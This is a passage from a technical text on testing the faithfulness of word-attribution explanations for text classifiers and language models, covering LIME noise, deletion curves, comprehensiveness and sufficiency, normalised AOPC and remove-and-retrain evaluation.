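When a rule needs several words at once, LIME errs in the other direction. Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas imply that, in a long text with equal sample weights, each of $p$ required words gets a weight of roughly

$$6\left(\frac{1}{p+1} - \frac{1}{p+2}\right).$$

A word's weight is 0.5 if the rule needs two words and 0.3 if it needs three, although deleting any one of them lowers the output by 1. The weight is smaller than 1 because many of the copies with words removed already lack another required word, and in those copies the word makes no difference.

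Comparing the linear model's predictions with the classifier's on new damaged copies that LIME did not use can reveal a poor fit. The errors should be reported separately for copies that lack one to three words and for copies that lack half, because a good overall fit can hide large errors close to the original text. If the errors are large only for small deletions, a smaller bandwidth may help, since it makes the nearest copies count more. But for a text with 20 distinct words, only 15% of LIME's samples lack three or fewer, so a narrower fit relies on less data and its weights become noisier.

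### Sampling noise

Two LIME runs on the same text and classifier can give different weights because each run draws different samples. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) ran LIME 100 times on each of several newsgroup posts and recorded the words with the largest weights. For one post from a classifier that separates electronics from cryptography, these words included "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in every run. For posts about Christianity and atheism, the words could differ between runs.

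The words "sternlight" and "netcom" look like a contributor's surname and internet provider, so Zhang and colleagues were too generous in thinking that the consistent choice of relevant words made the first classifier seem very credible. Repeated runs can show that LIME has enough samples, but not that the classifier bases its predictions on good evidence. They can't even show that the weights are right, because every run would repeat the 36% excess described above.

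Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the weights approach fixed values as the number of samples grows, but their bound on the number required is too large to help in choosing a setting. It grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and contains the factor $e^{10/\nu^2}$, which exceeds $10^{69}$ at the default bandwidth of 0.25. In practice far fewer samples are enough, as their simulations with 5,000 show. ELI5, a library with its own version of LIME, also uses 5,000 by default, though according to its documentation good results may require more.

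It is better to measure the noise directly, by running LIME 30 times with different random seeds and computing the mean and standard deviation of each word's weight. If the weight of "Posting" averaged −0.157 with a standard deviation of 0.01, an approximate 95% interval for the mean would be −0.157 ± 2 × 0.01/√30, or −0.161 to −0.153. If deleting the word changes the probability by an amount well outside this interval, noise does not explain the difference, and more samples will not remove it. Fixing the seed makes a result reproducible but does not reduce the noise. When repeated runs are impractical, one can instead resample the 5,000 stored results with replacement and refit the linear model each time, which needs no further calls to the classifier.

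### Testing a closed model through an open one

When a language model is available only through a company's interface, researchers can instead explain an open model that gives similar answers. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such an explanation also holds for the closed model, using 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The main task was BoolQ, in which a model reads a short passage and answers a true-or-false question about it.

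They deleted one sentence at a time from the prompt and recorded the change in the log-odds of "true" against "false". They then repeated the experiment with a sample of 10,000 single-word deletions. For each pair of models they computed $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's results that a linear function of the other's results can account for. These are the medians:

| Agreement between two models ($r^2$) | Sentence deletions | Single-word deletions |
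|---|---|---|
| Answers, all pairs | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| Attributions, all pairs | 0.451 | 0.168 |
| Attributions, two open models | 0.399 | 0.165 |
| Attributions, one open and one closed | 0.404 | 0.130 |

(The closed group includes some large Llama models that the researchers could reach only through an interface.) Agreement on the answers is nearly the same in both columns, but agreement on the attributions falls by more than half. The open models gave identical results on every repeat, and agreement between them falls just as much, so measurement noise can't be the reason. The fall is plausibly because a sentence often contains a whole piece of evidence that any competent model needs, whereas losing one word matters only if the model fails to reconstruct the meaning from the rest.

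Even 0.130 overstates how well the weights agree in size, because the measure ignores scale. Two models would agree perfectly if every weight in one were double the corresponding weight in the other. For a typical pair, using the open model's word weights without rescaling to predict the effect of deletions on the closed model would leave at least 87% of the variation unexplained.

Similar answers from two models are weak evidence that an explanation of one applies to the other. Much of the agreement on answers arises because both models separate true statements from false ones. Agreement on answers falls from 0.718 to 0.498 among questions whose correct answer is "true", while agreement on sentence attributions hardly changes.

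An open model is a better guide to which sentence most influences a closed model when the open model's own answer depends heavily on one sentence. Chlenski and colleagues ranked the questions by how strongly the most supportive sentence in the passage favoured the answer given by the open model Qwen 2.5-14B. In the top third, Qwen and the closed model GPT-4o had the same most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the other questions. Choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question found GPT-4o's most influential sentence 63% of the time in the top third, so some of this success requires no model. The method works worst where a developer most needs it, when the closed model is wrong and Qwen is right. In those cases, Qwen and the closed model agreed on the most influential sentence only 40–49% of the time across the closed models, even in the top third.

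If the closed model returns probabilities, there is little reason to rely on an open model's word weights, because leave-one-out on the closed model measures the effect of each deletion directly. The open model can still suggest which combinations of words to delete, as long as their effect is measured on the closed model. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their interfaces returned no log-probabilities. If a model returns only a label but samples its answers at random, the share of repeated calls that return a given label is an estimate of that label's probability. About 400 calls per altered text give a margin of error of 0.05, which is enough to test the 0.29 for "Posting" and "Host" but not a weight of 0.01.

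## Testing the order of the weights with deletion curves

Weights can be the wrong size and still rank the words correctly, as LIME's do for a linear classifier of TF-IDF scores. A correct ranking is good enough for someone who looks only at the few highest-weighted words. A deletion test checks the order and ignores the sizes:

1. Rank the words of the text from the highest weight to the lowest.
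2. Record the probability of the predicted label for the full text.
3. Remove the highest-ranked word and record the probability of the same label, even if a different label now has a higher one.
4. Remove the second word as well, then the third, and continue until no words remain.
5. Plot the probability against the number of words removed.

The resulting deletion curve drops early if the prediction depends mostly on the highest-ranked words. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) summarises the curve as an average fall,

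$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl[f_{\hat y}(x) - f_{\hat y}(x_{\setminus k})\bigr],$$

where $x_{\setminus k}$ is the text without its $k$ highest-ranked words.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures for a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label. If $x_{k}$ is the text with only its $k$ highest-ranked words, they are

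$$\mathrm{comprehensiveness} = f_{\hat y}(x) - f_{\hat y}(x_{\setminus k}), \qquad \mathrm{sufficiency} = f_{\hat y}(x) - f_{\hat y}(x_{k}).$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, because the predicted probability should drop when the important words are removed and stay about the same when only those words are kept. Averaging comprehensiveness over $k$ gives the AOPC. Averaging sufficiency gives the AOPC of the reversed order, since keeping the highest-ranked words is the same as removing the lowest-ranked ones. Both measures have become standard, though DeYoung and colleagues did not claim that they were the best.

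For the earlier review "funny, not dull", the Shapley values rank "funny" first, "not" second and "dull" last.

| Words removed | Left after removing the highest-ranked | Fall | Left after removing the lowest-ranked | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "not dull" | 0.4 | "funny, not" | 0 |
| 2 | "dull" | 0.8 | "funny" | 0 |
| 3 | nothing | 0.4 | nothing | 0.4 |
| Average | | 0.53 | | 0.13 |

Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.53 and sufficiency is 0.13. Weights of 40, 20 and −20 would get the same scores as the Shapley values of 0.4, 0.2 and −0.2. Leave-one-out gives "funny" and "not" equal weights, so its scores depend on how the software breaks the tie. If "not" comes first, comprehensiveness is still 0.53, but sufficiency rises to 0.27.

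Many researchers save queries by using only a few values of $k$. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, use 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, which takes five queries for a text of any length. An average over these five values is not comparable with an average over every value of $k$, because it leaves out the part of the curve beyond 50%.

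Both measures can be negative. According to *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), negative comprehensiveness means that the model becomes more confident without the supposedly important words, so the weights may be unfaithful. Negative sufficiency counts as a very good score, although it means that a fragment of the text gets a higher probability than the whole text. The higher probability may be due more to the fragment being unlike normal text than to the quality of the explanation.

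### The random baseline

Every order ends with an empty text, so even a useless ranking scores above zero. For "funny, not dull", the average comprehensiveness over the six possible orders is 0.36, and the best possible score is 0.53. A score is therefore hard to interpret without the average for random orders.

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, measured both quantities for a RoBERTa classifier on sentences from film reviews, deleting one word at a time:

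| Source of the order | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |

The gradient's score of 0.327 is much less impressive compared with 0.218 than with zero. The two random scores are nearly equal because removing a random set of words is the same as keeping a random set.

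For a single text, one random order can do well by luck, so averaging several is better. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, does this and also runs the test in ascending order of weight. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) compares its rankings with five random orders for each output. The rankings did better for 91% of outputs when words were removed, but for only 78% when they were added back. An average over all outputs could have hidden the outputs for which the explanation was no better than chance.

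A random baseline can also show that a measure is bad. Zhou and Shah tested a measure that adds words back from least to most important and correlates the probability with the number of words added. Random orders scored 0.599, higher than any explanation method, and LIME scored 0.342. This is probably because, with a good order, the probability barely changes until the last few words are added, so noise determines most of the ranks.

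### Why scores differ between classifiers

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend on the classifier as well as on the explanation. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, demonstrate this with two linear models of four features, each either present (1) or absent (0):

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.0x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4.$$

With all four features present, both models output 1, and the correct weight for each feature is its coefficient. Removing the features of $f_1$ from the highest weight to the lowest gives cumulative falls in output of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. For $f_2$ the falls are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90. Sufficiency is 0.50 for $f_1$ and 0.35 for $f_2$. Both explanations are correct, but the explanation of $f_2$ scores better on both measures because $f_2$ relies mostly on one feature.

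A random order averages 0.625 for both models, so the correct explanation of $f_1$ is only 0.125 better than chance. In a linear model, comprehensiveness and sufficiency always add up to the same total (1.25 here), so measuring both gives no more information than measuring one.

Interactions between features matter as well. Edin and colleagues compare a model in which either feature of a pair is enough with one that needs both:

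$$f_3 = 0.7(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \lor x_4), \qquad f_4 = 0.7(x_1 \land x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \land x_4).$$

In the OR model $f_3$, removing any single feature has no effect. The best order removes $x_1$ and $x_2$ first and gives falls of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0, so no explanation can have a comprehensiveness above 0.6. In the AND model $f_4$, the best order removes $x_1$ and then $x_3$, which breaks one pair at each step. The falls are 0.7, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0, so the maximum comprehensiveness is 0.925. The best attainable sufficiency is 0.325 for the OR model and 0.65 for the AND model.

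No single order is best on both measures for the OR model. The best order for comprehensiveness puts both features of one pair first, whereas the best order for sufficiency starts with one feature from each pair. An order that reaches 0.325 on sufficiency gets at most 0.425 on comprehensiveness. The same conflict arises for a review with redundant words such as "great" and "superb".

These limits also vary between real classifiers. On short Yelp reviews, Edin and colleagues found the highest attainable AOPC to be around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the maximum for the first model but far below it for the second. They found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared raw scores across models, and some of these used the comparison to argue that a particular training method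 makes a model easier to explain.

### Normalising by the attainable range

Their remedy is to find the lowest and highest AOPC that any order can reach for the given model and text, and to rescale the score:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{lower}}{\mathrm{upper} - \mathrm{lower}}.$$

(One equation in the paper has the upper limit in the numerator, apparently by mistake, but the algorithm uses the formula above.) The correct explanations of $f_1$ and $f_2$ now both score 1 on comprehensiveness and 0 on sufficiency.

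The exact version tries all $n!$ orders, or about 479 million for a text of 12 words. But the score depends only on which words are missing at each step, so a program that stores its results needs to query the classifier only once for each of the $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets of words. A text of 20 words would still take about a million queries.

For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds the order one word at a time. At each step it extends every partial order by each remaining word, adds up the falls so far, and keeps the $B$ best candidates. Two searches, one for the highest total and one for the lowest, take about $Bn^2$ queries altogether. With $B = 5$, a BERT model and a text of 100 words, this took about a minute on a high-end GPU.

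A beam of 5 was enough for most of the datasets, but AG-News, a collection of news articles, needed 1,000. Edin and colleagues suspect that some of its words have an effect only when removed together. In the OR model, for example, no single removal has any effect, so a search with $B = 1$ may start with $x_3$. It then removes the other feature in that pair, because doing so gives an immediate gain, and finds an upper limit of 0.4 instead of 0.6. An upper limit that is too low makes explanations look better than they are, and can give a normalised score above 1. Edin and colleagues therefore recommend doubling the beam until the limits stop changing.

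They tested twelve public models, built on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, with eight explanation methods. The table gives the Kendall correlation between rankings before and after normalisation on the longer texts. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
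| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The rankings of models changed much more than the rankings of methods. For comprehensiveness on AG-News, the correlation was 0.25, so about 37% of the pairs of models swapped places. The one exception was sufficiency on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, where some methods changed order but the models did not.

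Edin and colleagues conclude that normalisation is unnecessary for comparing methods on one model. This is mostly right, although on SNLI nearly one in ten pairs of methods swapped places on comprehensiveness. Normalisation can change the order of the methods' average scores because texts with a narrow range between the limits count for more after rescaling. It keeps the order the same on any single text, because it subtracts one number from every method's score and divides the results by another.

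Normalised scores have two weaknesses. First, a random order doesn't always score in the middle of the range. Its average AOPC is 0.417 for the OR model and 0.833 for the AND model, which normalise to 0.33 and 0.67. An explanation with no information would therefore seem twice as faithful for the AND model as for the OR model. Comparisons between models still need a random baseline, or a scale on which random orders score 0 on average and the best order scores 1.

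The other weakness is that correct weights may not get a perfect score. In the AND model, leave-one-out gives the four features weights of 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3, and the Shapley values are half of these. Both rank $x_1$ and $x_2$ first. But once $x_1$ is gone, removing $x_2$ changes nothing, so the AOPC is 0.85 and the normalised score is 0.73. To score 1, an explanation must rank $x_3$ or $x_4$ second, even though removing either one alone lowers the output by 0.3, compared with 0.7 for $x_2$.

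This makes low normalised scores hard to interpret. On the longer Yelp reviews, the best method scored 0.75 for a BERT model trained on IMDB but only 0.44 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same data. Edin and colleagues suggest that the RoBERTa model fits the methods' assumptions less well, such as the assumption that features act independently. If so, the low score could reflect both errors in the weights and interactions between words that no list of word weights can express.

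### Diagnosticity and soft removal

To compare measures of faithfulness, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, proposed diagnosticity, the probability that a measure gives a better score to the more faithful of two explanations. Nobody knows which of two real explanations is more faithful, so they paired explanations from LIME, leave-one-out and two gradient methods with random weights, and assumed that the random ones were worse.

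For BERT classifiers, comprehensiveness rated the method's explanation better in 76.7% of pairs and sufficiency did so in 73.6%, the best results among six measures. The worst measure, at 8.1%, was whether removing the top word flips the label. Removing a single word usually doesn't flip it, so most pairs tie on this measure, and ties count as failures.

The assumption behind these figures is doubtful for individual texts. If a gradient method produces badly wrong weights for a text, a good measure should rate the random weights higher, but diagnosticity counts that as an error. A figure of 76.7% therefore reflects the faults of both the measure and the methods.

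Zhao and Aletras used diagnosticity to argue for a softer kind of removal. Ordinary comprehensiveness treats all the words it removes alike, so two explanations with the same top two words get the same score even if they weight those words very differently. The soft version removes part of each word's signal instead. Let $a_i$ be the weight of word $i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For soft sufficiency, each number in the word's embedding survives with probability $a_i$ and otherwise becomes zero. For soft comprehensiveness, it survives with probability $1 - a_i$. If $D$ is the resulting fall in probability, with any rise counted as zero, and $D_0$ is the fall when every embedding is zero, then

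$$\text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}, \qquad \text{soft sufficiency} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{keep}}}{D_0}.$$

Higher is better for both. Across four datasets and five explanation methods, average diagnosticity rose from 0.394 for ordinary comprehensiveness to 0.529 for the soft version, and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. Even the higher figures are surprisingly low. Chan and colleagues had found a figure nearly twice as high for ordinary comprehensiveness. Differences in method between the two studies, and the ties created by counting every rise as zero, may explain part of the gap.

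The formulas also have a serious flaw, because an explanation can get a perfect score on both tests without distinguishing between any two words. If it gives every word a weight of 1, one test keeps the whole text and the other removes all of it.

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a milder form of this problem in practice. They examined a later version of the soft measures for large language models. This version keeps or drops each word's whole embedding. On IMDB reviews with a Llama model, random weights kept 80 words on average, while the gradient methods kept about 20. Random weights also had higher soft sufficiency (0.132) than the gradient methods (0.086 to 0.089).

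Their correction makes every method keep the same expected share of the text, $\pi$. It raises each weight to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the resulting weights average $\pi$. With $\alpha = 2$, for example, weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 become 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which lowers the expected share from 50% to 36%. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

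After the correction, random weights had the lowest average sufficiency for both the Llama and Mistral models. On average comprehensiveness, they still beat two or three of the eight methods for each model. On the film-review sentences of SST2, their comprehensiveness ranked first of the nine with one model and second with the other. Most methods beat random weights only when more than half of the text was kept. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need context or because the methods rank the top words wrongly.

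The correction is necessary for a fair comparison, but it partly defeats the purpose of the soft measures. Raising the weights to a power preserves their order but changes their relative sizes, so the test no longer applies to the sizes that the method reported.

### The circularity objection

Removing words and recording how the prediction changes is itself a way of explaining the prediction. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, point out that a deletion test with a single word is the same as leave-one-out. They argue that such tests measure how similar two explanation methods are, so the choice of alteration can determine which method scores best, as it does for infidelity.

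They compared leave-one-out with two other methods on a BERT sentiment classifier. One was input marginalization, which averages over BERT's guesses for a missing word, and the other was HEDGE, which scores a phrase by replacing the rest of the text with a padding token. Higher scores are better:

| Alteration in the test | Leave-one-out | Input marginalization | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the highest-ranked words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
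| Replace the highest-ranked words with BERT's guesses | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Replace the lowest-ranked words with padding | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each method scores best on the test that most resembles it. The last row is weaker evidence of this than the others because it also switches from removing important words to removing unimportant ones, which measures something different. But the first two rows differ only in how words are removed, and the best-scoring method still changes between them.

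The objection applies even more strongly to methods that search for the best score directly. Zhou and Shah used beam search to find the order with the largest difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. On the film-review sentences, beam search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740, compared with LIME's 0.682, and took slightly less time. With a beam of 1, it still reached 0.717 in less than a tenth of LIME's time. For image classifiers, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, go further and train a neural network to produce rankings with the best possible curves. They say this makes sense only if one accepts the curves as a measure of faithfulness.

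Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, allowed each method about 1,000 passes through the classifier. Even random search, which tries random sets of words and keeps the best one, beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 percentage points. The only method that consistently beat random search was another search, which started from several random sets and improved them step by step.

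Any explanation method can be made to win in this way. Zhou and Shah note that if explanations were scored by their distance from LIME's, LIME would come first. Sarpong and Commey observe a less extreme case in practice, where some researchers test whether the weights add up to the change in the prediction. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients pass this test by design. Passing it is also a weak predictor of the results of other tests. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, the error in the sum of the weights had a correlation of only −0.26 with how far a ranking beat random orders under deletion.

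Zhou and Shah reply that a search wins because it finds the explanation that the measure defines as best. Someone who accepts comprehensiveness and sufficiency as measures of an explanation's quality has no reason to prefer LIME's lower-scoring answer. This fits the view of Shanklin and colleagues that measures disagree because they test different claims about the model. If the claim is that removing these words in this order lowers the probability fastest, the search result is the best answer available, and searching for it is legitimate.

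The reply succeeds for that claim, but not for the broader claim that the ranking shows how important each word is. In the AND model, the winning order puts $x_3$ above $x_2$. This correctly identifies what to remove after $x_1$, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know which feature matters more by itself. The search also produces only a ranking, so it can't predict how far the probability will fall. Once a method has searched for a high score, that score shows how well the search worked and is no longer independent evidence about the explanation. The score is still a real test of LIME and Integrated Gradients, because they don't search for a high score and could have received a low one.

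Independent evidence has to come from tests that the search did not optimise, and Zhou and Shah ran several. Deleting words in the searched order flipped the label after 25.2% of them were removed, compared with 28.1% for LIME's order. But the searched order's rank correlation with the effects of single deletions was 0.438, below LIME's 0.527. (Leave-one-out scores exactly 1 on that measure, by construction.) Zhou and Shah also added random noise to the ranks, to check whether the order depended on a few unusual deletions, and the searched order's comprehensiveness remained the highest.

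All of these tests remove words from the texts given to the same classifier, so an explanation method could search for a good score on any of them. A method can't do this if the test uses information that the method doesn't have, so Zhou and Shah also trained classifiers on altered data in which only planted words or sentences predicted the label. When they planted sentences in the texts of one class only, 92% of the top words in the searched order were planted, compared with 84% for LIME. When they planted sentences in both classes, the figures were 67% for the searched order and 72% for LIME.

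## Whether removal tests hold when the altered text is unlike the training text

Word removal produces texts such as "funny, not" and "gorgeous a seductive an", which no reviewer would write. Many researchers doubt that a classifier's output on such texts reveals how it reads normal ones. Their argument has three steps:

1. Removing words creates out-of-distribution inputs, texts unlike any that the classifier saw in training.
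2. Training does not settle how the classifier treats such texts, so its output may reflect the damage as well as the missing words.
3. A fall in probability therefore need not show that the classifier used the removed words as evidence.

The clearest evidence that damage alone can change the output comes from images. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) trained a network to recognise objects in photographs, and it reached 76.68% accuracy. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a network trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the necessary information was still in the remaining pixels, and the original network failed because it had not been trained on such photographs.

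Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, found a similar failure in text classifiers built on RoBERTa. When every word was replaced with a mask token, classifiers that had learned the task from intact texts did worse than always choosing the most common label. A classifier should do at least that well even when the only information it has is the length of the text.

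### Nonsensical inputs that keep the prediction

Deleting words can also leave a prediction unchanged when it should change. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the least important word from an input as long as the prediction stayed the same. One model, which answers questions by picking out a phrase from a passage, chose the right phrase with 0.78 confidence when asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" It chose the same phrase with 0.91 confidence when only "did" remained of the question. On SNLI, another model still predicted a contradiction after the second sentence was cut from "Two man is dancing on the street" to "dancing", though its confidence fell from 0.977 to 0.706.

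The shortened questions averaged 2.3 words and the shortened SNLI sentences 1.5, so these cases were not rare. People scored 32 out of 100 on the shortened questions, compared with 81 on the full ones. An explanation consisting only of "did" would still have a sufficiency of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which counts as very good.

Feng and colleagues blame the model rather than the explanation method. In one example, a passage gives the practice grounds of two American football teams, and the question is where the Broncos practised. Deleting "Broncos" from the question makes it unanswerable, but the model gives the same answer with about the same confidence. A low weight for "Broncos" is therefore correct and reveals a fault in the model.

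That interpretation is convincing for a single deletion, but less so for a question reduced to "did". The passage stayed intact, so the model may choose the most likely answer in it whatever the question. Or it may use normal questions properly and rely on the passage alone only when the question makes no sense. Reducing the question to one word can't distinguish these possibilities. A better test would be to ask a different, well-formed question about the same passage and see whether the answer changes.

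### Whether behaviour on damaged text counts

Hase and colleagues consider the usual form of the objection too weak. They point out that, for a given classifier, replacing the words is clearly what caused the fall in probability. A classifier with masked text in its training data might have produced a different output, but it would not be the classifier being tested.

Their own argument is about what people take a weight to mean. People expect it to reflect what the classifier learned from its training data. If the altered text is unlike that data, the weight also depends on arbitrary features of the model, such as the random numbers from which training started. Hase and colleagues imagine a BERT classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Masking the only word of an input leaves just the mask token, so the weight of a word is

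$$\phi_{\text{word}} = f(\text{word}) - f(\text{mask}).$$

The mask token never occurs in the dictionary, so training does not determine $f(\text{mask})$. Two training runs could both give "fine" a 0.7 probability of being positive, while the first gives the mask token 0.3 and the second 0.8. The weight of "fine" would then be 0.4 in the first run and −0.1 in the second, although both classifiers learned the same thing about the word.

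The weight of −0.1 is still accurate, because masking "fine" does raise the probability by 0.1. A developer would need to know this if texts with redacted words will reach the classifier in use. But the measurement was made on damaged text, so it is no reason to think that the classifier treats "fine" as a sign of a negative review when the text is intact.

How much removing words lowers a classifier's accuracy depends on how they are removed. Hase and colleagues removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens in five ways, and measured the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on SNLI and on film-review sentences. Blocking attention and inserting the mask token lowered accuracy least. Setting the word's vector to zero lowered it by up to 10 points more than the mask token did. Averaging over BERT's predictions for the missing words, which produces the most natural texts, was regularly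 more than 10 points worse than the best method. But accuracy is only a rough measure of how unfamiliar the text is, because a fluent substitute can cause an error where a gap would not.

Scores can also change when the text is unfamiliar before anyone removes a word. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained BERT classifiers on one kind of review and explained their predictions on another. They used a version of sufficiency for which higher is better. For a classifier trained on Yelp reviews, the best explanation method scored 0.32 on Yelp and 0.45 on film-review sentences, which looks like an improvement. But random weights rose from 0.23 to 0.41, so the method's lead over them fell from 0.09 to 0.04. (The difference in length between the two kinds of text may account for part of the change.)

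Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend comparing every score with the score from random weights. This corrects for the average effect of removing a given number of words, but not for effects that depend on which words are removed. An explanation that picks words whose removal makes a sentence ungrammatical could still beat random weights.

### Retraining after removal

If the trouble is that the classifier never learned to read damaged text, one remedy is to train it on such text. Hooker and colleagues call their version ROAR, for "remove and retrain". Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted it to text:

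1. Train a classifier and compute feature weights for every text in the training and test sets.
2. Put a mask token in place of the 10% of words with the highest weights in each text.
3. Train a new classifier on the masked training texts and measure its accuracy on the masked test texts.
4. Repeat with 20%, 30% and so on, and compare the results with those for masking random words.

They mask words instead of deleting them because a text's length can be a clue to its label. If the weights are good, accuracy should fall faster than with random masking.

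Redundant words can make a correct explanation look bad on this test. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it", a correct explanation might give all the weight to "great". Once "great" is removed, the new classifier can learn to rely on "liked", so accuracy stays high. Recursive ROAR, from Madsen and colleagues, addresses this by recomputing the weights at every step, using the latest classifier and the masked texts. "Liked" then gets a high weight at the second step and is removed at the third.

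To turn the curves into a score, let $p(r)$ be the performance after masking the share $r$ of words with the highest weights, and $b(r)$ the performance after masking the same share at random. The score is the area between the two curves, divided by the area for an ideal explanation that brings performance down to its fully masked level at once:

$$\mathrm{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 \bigl[b(r) - p(r)\bigr]\,dr}{\int_0^1 \bigl[b(r) - b(1)\bigr]\,dr}.$$

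Random weights score about 0%. These are some of the results, averaged over five training runs:

| Dataset | Gradient, LSTM | Integrated Gradients, LSTM | Gradient, RoBERTa | Integrated Gradients, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 7.6% | 37.8% | 26.1% | 32.9% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 3.1% | 32.5% | 25.4% | 35.1% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 18.7% | −13.9% | 50.7% | 56.7% |
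| bAbI-3 (artificial puzzles) | 73.0% | 25.9% | 34.0% | −27.9% |

Integrated Gradients does better than the plain gradient on film reviews but much worse on the puzzles. On SNLI, it is worse than random for the LSTM but better than the gradient for RoBERTa. Madsen and colleagues conclude that nobody can recommend one method for all tasks and models, which agrees with Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness must be judged case by case.

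The main problem with retraining is that it tests a different classifier from the one being explained. The earlier newsgroup classifier checks only for "Host". Once that word is removed from every post, a new classifier can stay accurate by learning from "God" and "evidence", so ROAR rates the correct explanation as poor. The recursive version then masks "God" and "evidence" too, but by that point it is testing explanations of a new classifier that uses those words. Conversely, removing a person's list of religious words would lower the accuracy of any retrained classifier, even though the original classifier ignored them.

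The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR has the same problem. Each example is a list of 16 numbers,

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10},$$

and the label is positive if $z > 0$. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are non-zero, so only four features carry information about $z$. The other twelve contain noise, most of it from the random number $\eta$, which affects all 16 features. Removing the twelve noise features quickly ruined the accuracy of a linear model, whereas a retrained model lost nothing until all twelve had gone. Hooker and colleagues took this to show that removal without retraining gives credit to a worthless ranking.

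But the original model does use the noise features. Because they reveal $\eta$, the model can subtract it from the informative features. The least-squares weights are proportional to

$$\mathbf{a} - \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{|\mathbf{d}|^2 + 0.01}\,\mathbf{d},$$

which in general is non-zero for all 16 features. Accuracy falls after their removal because the model can no longer cancel the noise. Plain removal correctly detected what this model relied on, while ROAR detected which features a new model would need. When Madsen and colleagues used a linear model's own weights as the explanation on this problem, ordinary ROAR rated them below the ideal order, although no explanation of a linear model could be more accurate. Recursive ROAR gave them the ideal score.

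Retraining can also leak the label. If the weights mark "bad" as evidence for "negative", masking removes it from negative reviews but leaves it in positive ones. The retrained classifier can then learn that "bad" indicates a positive review. Madsen and colleagues saw RoBERTa's performance on bAbI-3 rise slightly at 60% masking, and argue that leakage can make an explanation look worse than it is but never better. By that argument, leakage won't make a poor explanation pass the test, but it can still make a comparison between two methods unfair if one leaks more than the other. For images, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR scores have a persistent bias related to how blurry an explanation is.

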